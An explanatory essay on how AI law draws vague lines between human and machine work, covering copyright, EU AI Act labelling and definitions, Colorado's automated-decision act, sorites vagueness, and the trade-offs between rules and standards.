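# How AI Law Handles Vague Lines Between Human Work and Machine Output

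## Where law must separate human work from machine output

Many laws now depend on how much of a text, a picture or a decision came from a person and how much from a computer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports that in 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, then head of the office, thought the crucial question was whether a work was basically a person's, "with the computer merely being an assisting instrument". Much more now depends on the answer. American copyright covers only what a person created. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, has since 2 August 2026 required companies to mark or label some machine-made content. Colorado has a new law on software that influences decisions about loans, jobs and housing. Legislators and officials drew these lines at different times and for different purposes, mostly in vague terms.

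### One refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a loan officer at a lender with offices in Denver and Dublin gives an ordinary commercial chatbot an applicant's bank statements and asks for a report on the credit risk. The chatbot writes a thousand words and ends by recommending refusal. The officer corrects two figures, rewrites the opening, puts the report in the file and refuses the loan. Whether a person or a machine did this depends on which of four legal questions a lawyer is asking.

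One such area is copyright, the author's exclusive right to copy and sell a work. It protects expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds, and leaves ideas and facts free for everyone. The applicant's income is a fact, so nobody owns it, whether a person or a machine wrote the report. The report's sentences are expression, but American copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office holds that people own what they wrote themselves, along with any creative arrangement or modification of machine material, but that purely AI-generated passages get no protection. It also holds that writing a prompt does not make someone the author, at least with the tools generally available in early 2025. So the officer's new opening probably qualifies and the chatbot's paragraphs do not. How much rewriting would turn a machine paragraph into a human one must be judged case by case, and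 the Office thinks "few bright-line rules" are possible.

Article 50 of the AI Act contains several disclosure duties, which are obligations to tell people that a machine made something or that they are dealing with one. The provider, the company that supplies the chatbot under its own name, must build a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, into its output. The deployer, the organisation that uses the chatbot, must visibly label deep fakes and text that it publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, treat an organisation's internal documents as unpublished, so the Dublin report needs no label. Its text should still carry the provider's mark, because the Commission counts an AI-generated summary as synthetic content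 even when human writing surrounds it. If the officer had written the report alone and used the chatbot only to fix the spelling, the report would not need a mark.

Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which is software that processes personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. Lending is one of the seven fields it covers. The main duties begin when the software's output "materially influences" the decision, which means that the output affects the outcome and is more than a de minimis factor (one too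 small for the law to take into account).

The act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. The chatbot in Denver did all that, but it also recommended refusal, and the act lists recommending as an example of influence. The applicant could probably claim an explanation within thirty days and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", a fresh review by someone with the authority to change the result. Without the chatbot's recommendation, the lender would have a fair argument that the act did not apply.

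The remaining question is whether the software counts as "AI". Article 50 applies only to an "AI system" as the AI Act defines it, and without a definition a lender could not tell whether a credit scorecard in a spreadsheet carries the same duties as a chatbot. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) compared existing definitions with what law needs from a definition. The definitions were far too broad, covering even game-playing programs, and most relied on equally vague words, such as "intelligence" or "goals". Schuett advised legislators to drop the term and name the risky techniques, uses and capabilities instead. Colorado's act goes part of the way, since it leaves artificial intelligence out of its list of definitions and defines ADMT by what the software is for. But it exempts a spreadsheet only if it requires human analysis and contains no machine learning, so a lender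 still has to check how the tool works.

### Vague words and ambiguous ones

"Materially", "sufficient" and "substantially" are vague terms, meaning they have borderline cases that no further fact would settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again or thinking harder about the word does not help. There is also no sharp point at which the borderline cases begin.

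Vagueness is a different problem from missing evidence. If nobody kept the chatbot's first draft, nobody may be able to say how much of the report the officer rewrote, but there is a true answer, and better records would have supplied it. Even if complete records show that the officer changed 38% of the words, there may be no true answer to whether that is "substantial".

An ambiguous term has two distinct meanings. "Child", for example, can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, but a drafter has good reason to separate them because they are resolved differently. A drafter can remove the ambiguity in "child" by choosing one meaning, but if that meaning is "young person", the term is still vague about how young the person must be.

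Courts have to answer yes or no even when a legal term is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road behind a tractor, when it was an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed. The Lord Chief Justice reasoned that the regulations existed partly to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage, and that for this purpose the coop was a vehicle. Both courts understood the word, but they disagreed about whether it covered the coop. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) argues that law cannot eliminate this sort of vagueness, so drafters have to manage it.

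### Three scales in one question

The question "How much of it was the machine?" is ambiguous as well as vague. It can refer to the quantity of output, such as the share of the words the machine produced, to control over how the thing came out, or to causal influence, meaning whether the result would have been different without the machine. These can easily differ. An officer who rewrites every sentence of the report but goes along with the recommendation has produced human prose and a machine-influenced refusal. Another officer might read the bank statements, decide to refuse, and only then have the chatbot write all thousand words. That report is almost entirely machine text, but the machine had no effect on the decision.

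The quantity of human work looks the easiest to measure, and researchers have tried. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) proposes a system that would give an examiner the human share of an essay as a percentage. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) shows that one such score can be badly wrong, although it had agreed with 96% of human judgments when people compared pairs of texts. The score is based on how much less surprising a text is to a language model once the model has seen the person's prompt. If the text has 100 units of surprise without the prompt and 40 with it, the prompt explains 60% of the surprise, and the person gets 60% of the credit.

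Amin and colleagues then added eight random codes to a prompt that otherwise contained only a title, and told the model to copy them into its article. Random codes are hard to guess but easy to predict once seen, so including them raised the share of the article credited to the human. On the 30 news items where the researchers ran the full comparison, the codes raised that share more than moving from a title to a summary did. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when scored against the full prompt and 15% when scored against the prompt without the codes.

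A better score would not fix a deeper problem, which is that the record may not show who wrote a prompt. Suppose a person should get 60% credit for a prompt they wrote and none for one they pasted from another chatbot. The record looks identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the record must give both the same score. A score of 30% minimizes the largest possible error, but it is wrong by 30 points either way.

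Under the Commission's guidelines, whether AI output needs a mark depends on whether the meaning, style or intent has changed, not on how many words the machine produced. The guidelines list AI translation among the minor alterations that need no mark, even though the machine produces every word, while a three-line AI summary needs one.

The Copyright Office looks for human control, which is hard to rank on a single scale. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) sorts text into six levels by how it was produced: fully human writing, autocomplete, a simple prompt, a detailed prompt, a long conversation and a multi-step pipeline. These descriptions are useful, but a higher level does not mean less human control. Someone who argues with a chatbot for an hour may well determine more of the result than someone who types one line.

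Everyday labels tend to conflate the amount of machine text with the degree of human control. *Project Rachel* (2025), a paper on whether an AI can become a scholarly author, describes AI-assisted writing as people using tools to refine or expand their own ideas and prose. It describes AI-generated content as text that algorithms produce "primarily", with "minimal human intervention". A report that is 90% machine text but written under close human direction meets the first condition, on quantity, and fails the second, on control.

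### What drafters can do about it

Legislators have long managed vague lines, and most of their techniques are familiar from ordinary law. Some techniques replace the vague word with a rule, which states in advance which facts decide the result. Others keep a standard, which leaves the judgment to whoever applies it, and give that person some help.

| Technique | How it works | Everyday example |
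|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | The result turns on a measured quantity | The blood-alcohol limit for drivers |
| Factor test | A judge weighs a list of considerations, none of them decisive | Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor |
| Exclusion list | Named things fall outside the law, whatever its general definition covers | A sales tax that leaves out bread and medicine |
| Rebuttable presumption | A court draws a conclusion from a few easily proved facts unless the other side disproves it | A letter with the right address and postage reached its addressee |
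| Severance | A court treats the parts separately instead of classifying the whole | A judge strikes one unlawful clause and enforces the rest of the contract |
| Safe harbour | Certain conduct is guaranteed to count as compliance | An American who prepays as much as last year's tax bill usually owes no penalty for underpaying this year |
| Process duty | People must follow set steps or keep records | A restaurant logs its refrigerator temperatures |
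| Illustrative examples | The drafter attaches sample cases to a general phrase | A ban on "sharp objects, such as knives" in hand luggage |
| Delegation to a regulator | The legislature states the aim and an agency writes the detail | Congress calls for safe drinking water and an agency sets the limit for arsenic |

One statute can use several of these at once. Colorado's act excludes fourteen technologies, including calculators, firewalls and spell-checking, and its definition of influence sets no percentage. Deployers must keep records for three years. Under a small safe harbour, a prominent public notice near the point where customers deal with the lender counts as telling them about the software. The attorney general must write rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties are due to begin. The Copyright Office relies on severance. It registered a comic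 book's text and arrangement but refused to register the pictures made by an image generator.

### Four tests of a technique

A technique makes a vague line workable to the extent that it passes four tests. The first is whether informed people classify the same case alike. Ordinary words do poorly on this test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that individuals answer the question inconsistently. A statutory phrase should do better among the lawyers, officials and compliance staff who must apply it.

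The second test is whether the line serves the law's purpose, since agreement on a misplaced line is of little use. For example, a statute might entitle loan applicants to an explanation whenever a machine wrote more than half of the report. Anyone with the word counts could apply that rule. But it would cover an officer who decided alone and had a chatbot type up the reasons, and miss one who obeyed a machine's one-word recommendation and wrote the report by hand. Schuett calls these errors over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness.

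The third test is whether the line resists relabelling, so that no one can change the legal answer without changing what happened. The human-contribution score failed this test when random codes changed it. A lender in Colorado might try to change the answer by renaming a recommendation a "summary". The Commission has tried to close one such loophole. Text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. But a spelling check or a cursory approval does not count as review, and any substantive AI rewriting after the sign-off cancels the exemption. Schuett's list of six requirements for a legal definition does not include this test, though it covers the other three in some form.

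Finally, it must be practical to prove which side of the line a decision falls on. The lender has the evidence about a loan decision, and the applicant sees only the refusal. Part of Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is that the reviewer "does not default to the system output", which depends on how she reasoned. The lender can easily log that she opened the bank statements, but would find it much harder to show that she weighed them and would have gone against the chatbot if they had supported a different decision.

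## What legal theory says about vague lines

Even if the lender in Denver had perfect records showing who wrote every word of the credit report, it would still face an old puzzle about small changes. Philosophers usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces the name "sorites" to *soros*, Greek for "heap". One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap.

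### One word at a time

The same argument works on editing:

1. A 1,000-word report that a chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt is not human work.
2. If a text is not human work, an editor cannot make it human work by replacing one more machine-written word with a word of her own.
3. So the report is not human work after one replacement, or after two, or after 1,000.

By the thousandth replacement the editor has chosen every word, so the conclusion that the text is still machine output looks false, at least as far as the wording goes, even though no single step looked wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sorites arguments come in pairs, and this one also works in reverse. If the chatbot's words replace those in a report the officer wrote alone, one at a time, then by the same reasoning the report is still human work when none of her words are left. A company that wants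 to avoid a label and a regulator who wants to impose one can each start from the end that suits them.

Anyone who rejects the second step has to accept that some particular word, perhaps the 413th, makes the difference. Some philosophers accept this and hold the "epistemic" view that there is a sharp boundary but people cannot know where it lies. Others think there is nothing to know in borderline cases. The two views are much the same in practice for a compliance officer, since nobody can tell her which word it is. The difference matters more to a judge, because every dispute has a correct answer on the epistemic view, even if nobody can know it, while on the other view some disputes have no answer until the judge supplies one.

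Replacing "mostly machine-written" with a richer term such as "human authorship" does not remove the vagueness. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought that abstract terms such as "reasonable care" are not vague in the way that "heap" is, because they ask the judge to work out a theory of what care requires, which then draws the line. On that view, "human authorship" calls for an account of what authorship is and why copyright rewards it. But a sorites argument needs only an ordered series of cases on a dimension that matters, and authorship has many of these. If everything else stays the same, adding one more instruction to a prompt surely never turns a customer into an author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law and language similarly argues that a theory of careless driving would be defective if it implied that the loss of one molecule of rubber from a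 worn tyre could turn careful driving into careless driving.

### Settled cores and disputed edges

Lawyers mostly cope with the paradox by avoiding the middle of the series. The British legal philosopher Hart gave the classic account in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are doubtful. He argued that general words have "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases". For "AI-generated text", a news article that a chatbot wrote from its headline is in the core. An article that a journalist wrote and ran through a spell-checker clearly falls outside the term. The loan officer's report is in the penumbra.

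Lon Fuller, Hart's main critic in this debate, doubted that words alone settle even a rule's core cases. He asked whether a ban on vehicles in the park would cover a working military truck that local patriots want to set up there as a memorial. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) explains that the truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought no one could say whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Machine translation raises a similar problem in AI law. It is machine output in the ordinary sense, but the European Commission's guidelines exempt it from marking.

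Hart and Dworkin disagreed about what judges do in borderline cases. Hart thought the law does not settle these cases, so judges have discretion, while Dworkin thought there is virtually always a right answer. If Hart is right, the loser is held to a duty that did not clearly exist when he acted, which is awkward for a publisher deciding today whether an article needs an AI label.

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that better drafting could not get rid of the penumbra. Vagueness, he claims, is a feature of law itself as well as of its language. Judges interpret statutes using principles, precedents and purposes, which are also vague, so defining a term moves the problem to the words of the definition. He accepts that courts often cannot decide a case simply by giving effect to what the law requires, and he argued in his earlier thesis that they cannot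 always treat like cases alike. Judges still have a separate duty to settle the dispute.

More detail can still shrink the penumbra considerably. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) examined moderation decisions on r/AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. Judged against the rules' titles alone, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous. Adding the short explanations in the forum's sidebar cut that to 8.8%, and adding the full wiki cut it to 7.4%. Ambiguity fell mainly among removals, because a moderator who deletes a post needs a specific rule that authorises it, while approving a post requires only that no rule forbids it. The sidebar explanations accounted for most of the drop, and some ambiguity remained even with the full wiki, which is about what one would expect from Endicott's argument. A forum is an easier test than a legal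 system, though, because few of its users hire lawyers to look for gaps.

### Vague on purpose

Sometimes a precise rule is possible but unwise. Road traffic law sets precise speed limits, but it also has offences of careless driving, because people can drive badly in too many ways to list. Lawyers in some countries call such provisions "general clauses". *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes them as deliberately imprecise, so that judges can reach a fair result where a specific rule would work badly or does not exist. A phrase like "meaningful human review" is a natural candidate for a general clause, because a reviewer could easily satisfy a rule requiring ten minutes per file by leaving the file open on a screen.

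The drawback of a vague statute is that it passes some of the legislature's power to judges, prosecutors and agencies, who may stretch the law a long way. Ogale (2022) therefore connects vague statutes to the American doctrine that limits how far Congress may delegate its lawmaking power. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a cautionary tale. The act began in 1986 as a law against hacking. It punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to certain government computers, and in 1996 Congress extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. By then employees had computers on their desks and policies about how to use them, so the same words could plausibly make it a crime to check personal email at work. Until 2021, the act's reach depended on which court heard the case and whom prosecutors chose to charge. That year the Supreme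 Court adopted a narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, by six votes to three, holding that a policeman who looked up a licence plate for private reasons had broken his department's policy but not the statute.

Another common defence of vague wording is that people who disagree about details can all vote for "meaningful" review and fight about its meaning later. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask a panel of raters whether a policy allows a concrete case. If a share *x* say yes, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when all 30 raters agree, 0.36 when they split 27 to 3, and 1 when they split evenly. The policy's score is the average over many cases.

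In four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, vaguer statements did not win more support across opposing camps. In a British experiment on drafting common ground, vaguer statements drew less strong agreement and more lukewarm responses, while opposition barely changed. Language models playing stakeholders rated the statements in both analyses. Dong and colleagues compared these models with people on one set of policies, and the two rankings matched only moderately (a correlation of 0.48). The participants were also citizens, not legislators trading votes. These results weaken the claim that vague wording persuades the public, but leave open whether it helps a bill through committee.

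A drafter could also use the measure to compare two versions of a clause before either is enacted, because it quantifies how consistently informed people classify the same case. The comparison is valid only if the same raters apply both versions to the same cases.

### What a rule costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a matter of timing. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards. Working out the content in advance takes a lot of work, but then everyone can look it up. A standard takes little work to enact, but each adviser, official or judge who applies it has to work out what it requires.

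In a hypothetical example, a law on labelling machine text could be written as a rule or as a standard. A rule that lists exactly which kinds of editing count would cost 1,000,000 to draft and 10 for each text checked. A standard ("label text that is substantially machine-made") would cost 100,000 to draft and 100 for each text, because each check requires judgment. The rule costs 900,000 more to draft but saves 90 per text, so the totals are equal at 10,000 texts. At 5,000 texts the standard is cheaper by 450,000, and at 20,000 the rule is cheaper by 900,000.

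Fast-moving technology raises the number of cases needed to justify a rule. Suppose new tools make the list obsolete every two years and each redraft costs as much as the original, while the standard lasts a decade. Five versions of the rule cost 5,000,000 before anyone applies them, so the break-even point rises from 10,000 cases to about 54,400. Dickinson likewise argues that the clarity of rules becomes a liability when the facts change faster than legislatures or agencies can update them. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and prepare for lawsuits, so revisions are slow as well as costly. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) chooses a standard for judging how developers train models on copyrighted work, partly for the same reason.

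Publishers, advertisers and civil servants must decide whether a text needs a label far more than 54,400 times, which favours rules, even short-lived ones. Disputes over who wrote a partly machine-made novel are rarer and differ more from one another, which favours a standard. Dickinson would go further and rely mostly on general law that predates the technology. But people would then have to wait for judges, and his own example shows that the wait can be long.

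The example so far leaves out mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs 500, and the rule gives one in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the standard. Errors then add 100 per case to the cost of the rule and 25 to the cost of the standard. The rule's saving per case falls from 90 to 15, and the break-even point rises to 60,000 cases, assuming no redrafting. Kaplow warns against blaming such errors on rules in general, since a rule may be simple or complex. A 50% threshold and a forty-page list of editing tasks are both rules, and the list should give fewer wrong answers.

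### A 50% threshold

Suppose the law requires a label when a machine wrote more than 50% of a text's words, and a writer has a 1,000-word article with 520 machine-written words. If she rewrites 30 of them, the machine's share drops from 52% to 49% and she no longer needs a label, though her readers are no better informed. She could also avoid the label by adding 40 words of her own, which would bring the share to exactly 50%. The threshold settles the sorites paradox by decree, because a single word can decide whether the law requires a label, but nothing readers care about changes at that word.

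Thresholds have a general weakness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that they set discrete boundaries, while most risks vary continuously. Its examples are laws that identify powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, such as the EU AI Act with its figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls computation a simple, clean and imprecise stand-in for a model's ability to do harm. Thresholds are less of a problem when the number is not a stand-in for something else, as when Parliament sets value added tax at 20%.

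Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose the regulator's tool can be wrong by up to ten percentage points in either direction. The 49% article may then score between 39% and 59%, and any article between 40% and 60% may come out on either side of the line. If the regulator acts only on scores above 60%, to avoid false accusations, an article that is 70% machine-written can escape. If it acts on every score above 50%, a writer must keep the true share at 40% or less to be safe. The writer with 520 machine words would need to rewrite 120 of them instead of 20. The legal threshold is 50%, but the threshold in practice is somewhere between 40% and 70%, depending on who bears the risk of error. Real detectors would blur the line further because their errors have no fixed limit.

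### When vagueness makes a law invalid

American courts can strike down a law for being too vague under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law*, a criminal law must have "sufficient definiteness that ordinary people can understand what conduct is prohibited" and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered to show the police "credible and reliable" identification and left each officer to decide what was credible. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down part of a sentencing law that counted as violent any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". It struck down similar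 clauses in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) and *United States v. Davis* (2019).

*Johnson* is less of a threat to AI laws than it sounds. The sentencing law in that case made judges estimate the risk posed by an imaginary typical version of the crime, and the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to a person's actual conduct. Colorado's "materially influences", which x.AI attacks as vague, is that kind of standard. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil business regulation than in criminal law.

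Courts treat vague laws about speech more strictly because, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains, such laws make speakers "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to. A newspaper unsure whether using grammar software triggers a label might label everything or give up the software. Rulings are also hard to predict. The legal scholar Johnson (2023) argues that the Court's stated test hardly explains its past decisions and gives little guidance for the next one.

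*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) divides the European principle of legal certainty into foreseeability, stability, consistency and publication. In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), a case about press coverage of the drug thalidomide, the European Court of Human Rights held that people must be able to foresee the consequences of their acts to a reasonable degree, if necessary with legal advice. It added that many laws are inevitably vague, because complete certainty would make them too rigid. That gives the AI Act considerable latitude to use vague wording. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies "fuzzy" phrases in the Act, such as "strictly necessary" and "to the extent to which", and suggests that statements containing them are true to a degree. That describes them well, but a court still has to decide whether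 a requirement is met.

Official guidance can help a vague law satisfy the principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists rulemaking, advisory opinions and interpretive guidance among the tools agencies use to narrow vague statutes. Guidance can also make the law less stable, since even clear guidance is hard to plan around if it changes every year.

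### What to expect from each technique

From these arguments a drafter can predict roughly how each technique will behave.

| Technique | Likely strength | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | People agree once they share a measurement | Small edits cross the line, and the number may miss the point |
| Factor test | Judges can follow the law's purpose and cope with new tools | Every case is costly, and two judges may weigh the same facts differently |
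| Exclusion list | Common cases need no argument | The list ages, and sellers have a reason to borrow a listed name |
| Rebuttable presumption | The burden of proof can fall on whoever has the records | The vague word returns as soon as the other side contests the presumption |
| Severance | Nobody has to give one verdict on a mixed work | Human and machine words may be mixed within a sentence |
| Safe harbour | Cautious firms get certainty while the standard still covers everyone else | Firms may do what earns protection and nothing more |
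| Process duty | Firms know what to do and can prove that they did it | A firm can follow every step without any effect on the result |
| Illustrative examples | The settled core grows | Lawyers argue about which example a new case resembles |
| Delegation to a regulator | An agency can revise faster than a legislature | Nobody knows the details until the agency acts |

Severance works well for a comic book with human text and machine pictures. In the loan report, a court could separate the officer's opening from the chatbot's paragraphs. But if she changed every third word of a paragraph, the sorites problem would arise again within that paragraph.

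Failures in exclusion lists are harder to notice. Colorado's list includes spell-checking, but a product sold as a spell-checker may now offer to rewrite whole paragraphs. A list that excludes tools by name would exempt the rewriting too. The drafter could instead exclude any tool that "only corrects spelling", whatever its name, but then someone has to decide whether replacing a clumsy word is a correction.

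Combining a numerical threshold with a vague standard reduces some of the weaknesses. If the 50% figure created only a presumption, a writer above it would have to show that she controlled the text closely enough to need no label. Below it, the regulator would have to show that she did not. They would still argue over the vague word "closely", and the tool would still make errors. But rewriting 30 words to get below the threshold would only shift the burden of proof.

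## Statutory definitions of an AI system

In a dispute over a refused loan, a lawyer has to decide whether the law covers the software before anyone can argue about how much it influenced the decision. The EU's AI Act applies to an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines in a single sentence. Colorado's act doesn't define AI. It covers almost any software that people use to make decisions about other people, then lists exceptions. Laws aimed at the most powerful AI models measure the computation used to train them.

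### The EU's seven elements

The EU took most of its sentence from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries that revised its own definition in 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the EU version into seven elements. The Commission released this guidance in February 2025 and adopted it formally in July. It does not bind the courts. An AI system:

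1. is machine-based;
2. operates with "varying levels of autonomy";
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has explicit or implicit objectives;
5. "infers" from its input how to generate outputs;
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs.

Most elements of the EU AI Act's definition exclude very little. Every computer is machine-based, and the European Commission would also count quantum and biological computers. Adaptation is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt. Nearly every useful program has some objective and produces output that somebody acts on.

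The EU gives autonomy more weight than the OECD does, but its test is easy to pass. The OECD mentions autonomy only in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ in autonomy and adaptiveness. Article 3(1) puts it in the main clause, and the Commission treats it as a necessary condition. Yet a program that waits for someone to type in the data passes if it then produces a result that nobody specified exactly. Only tools that a person operates by hand throughout fail. The phrase "varying levels" also sets no minimum, so it gives a lender little help in deciding which of its programs count. The loan officer's chatbot passes, and so does a form that turns an applicant's answers into a score.

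### What "infers" excludes

Whether a program counts as an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers". Recital 12, one of the act's introductory paragraphs, gives the word two senses. In the first, a system infers when it produces an output from an input during use, which almost any program does. In the second, it infers during development if it derives a model from data or encoded knowledge. The Commission relies mainly on the second sense, so the classification depends on how the developers made the software. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails is an AI system. So is an expert system, a program that reasons from facts and rules supplied by human specialists.

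Recital 12 also says that the definition should not cover systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission lists four kinds of software that may fall outside:

- **Aids to mathematical optimisation**, such as a model that speeds up a weather simulation.
- **Basic data processing**, such as a database filter, a sales dashboard or a spreadsheet without AI features.
- **Classical heuristics**, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and rates each position by a fixed formula.
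- **Simple prediction**, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

*The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) finds no obvious logic behind the Commission's examples, and the criticism is well supported. The Commission names searching and sorting among the operations by which an expert system can "reason", but excludes databases that sort. It counts "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, but excludes a chess program that plays by searching through moves. It calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a prominent example of AI, yet sixteen paragraphs later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", so a hospital with an old diagnosis program could find support for classifying it either way.

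The Commission classifies systems by their technique, which Article 3(1) and Recital 12 describe, but also by their sophistication. It accepts that simple predictors may technically use machine learning but excludes them because of their performance, without saying how well a system must perform to count. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), which offers practitioners a questionnaire for classifying their own systems, combines autonomy and inference in one yes-or-no question. This is simple, but it leaves the difficult judgment to whoever answers the question.

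### The same formula on both sides

The most expensive argument is about logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades. A computer goes through the records of past borrowers and finds the weights that best separate those who repaid from those who did not. Suppose the resulting formula is

*z* = 0.4 + 0.5*a* − 1.2*b*

where *a* is the applicant's income in units of €20,000 and *b* is the number of missed payments. The estimated chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Someone who earns €40,000 and has missed one payment gets a *z* of 0.2 and a 55% chance. With a second missed payment, *z* falls to −1.0 and the chance to 27%.

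The weights came from data, as they do in machine learning, but the Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself is outside the definition, or only that tools for speeding it up are. The Commission concedes that "those models have the capacity to infer", but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of established use as a sign of this, although length of use is not among the seven elements of the definition.

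The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human-rights group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression is within the definition. Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), a law-firm commentary, calls the line arbitrary because a simple statistical model falls outside it while a neural network performing nearly identical computations falls inside. (The commentary's complaint that the Commission excludes rule-based expert systems is wrong, at least for the version adopted in July.) The computations can even be identical, since a network with a single neuron of the classic type computes exactly the formula above. If a developer trains it on the same records in the usual way, it should arrive at practically the same weights as the regression. A lender could describe one scorecard as either a regression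 or a very small neural network, and the applicant's result would be the same.

In real scorecards, *z* may depend on income bands instead of raw income, and software may choose where each band begins and ends. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) reports that credit scoring often combines regression with partly automated banding, and tries to determine which levels of automation amount to inference. These levels form a sorites series that runs from a points table written by hand by a credit manager to a deep neural network. In between, a computer may set the points, then the bands, then choose which facts to use. No single step seems to be the one at which the software begins to infer.

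Earlier drafts of the act were easier to apply. The original proposal had an annex listing the methods that counted as AI. Another draft covered only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and it listed logistic regression as machine learning. Legislators replaced the lists with the word "infers", partly to keep up with new technology. The same paper finds that practitioners and regulators are still unsure whether regression counts as AI.

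The AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, so it matters whether the definition of AI covers simple statistical methods. In the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), financial firms said that most credit scores rest on traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees, and asked the EU not to disrupt them. CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, wants regression-based systems to stay under the high-risk rules because they can do as much damage in lending, insurance and welfare, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. CDT Europe has the better argument about the law's purpose, since an applicant loses the same loan whichever method the lender used. The best reason for leniency is that short formulas are easy to inspect, which would justify lighter duties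 for transparent scorecards. An exemption based on a method's age would also cover a regression with 500 inputs that nobody can follow.

### Listed systems that escape the duties

Most AI systems have no duties under the act. The demanding ones fall on high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify, in eight areas such as employment, policing and access to essential services. Article 6(3) then lets the provider take a listed system back out if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must meet one of four conditions:

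- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type.
- It improves the result of finished human work, such as the wording of a draft.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by indexing the file.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system needs to meet only one of the conditions to be exempt from high-risk classification. The provider judges whether it does, and does not have to assess the risk separately. The Commission wants the exemption read narrowly, and adding a human sign-off is not enough by itself to qualify.

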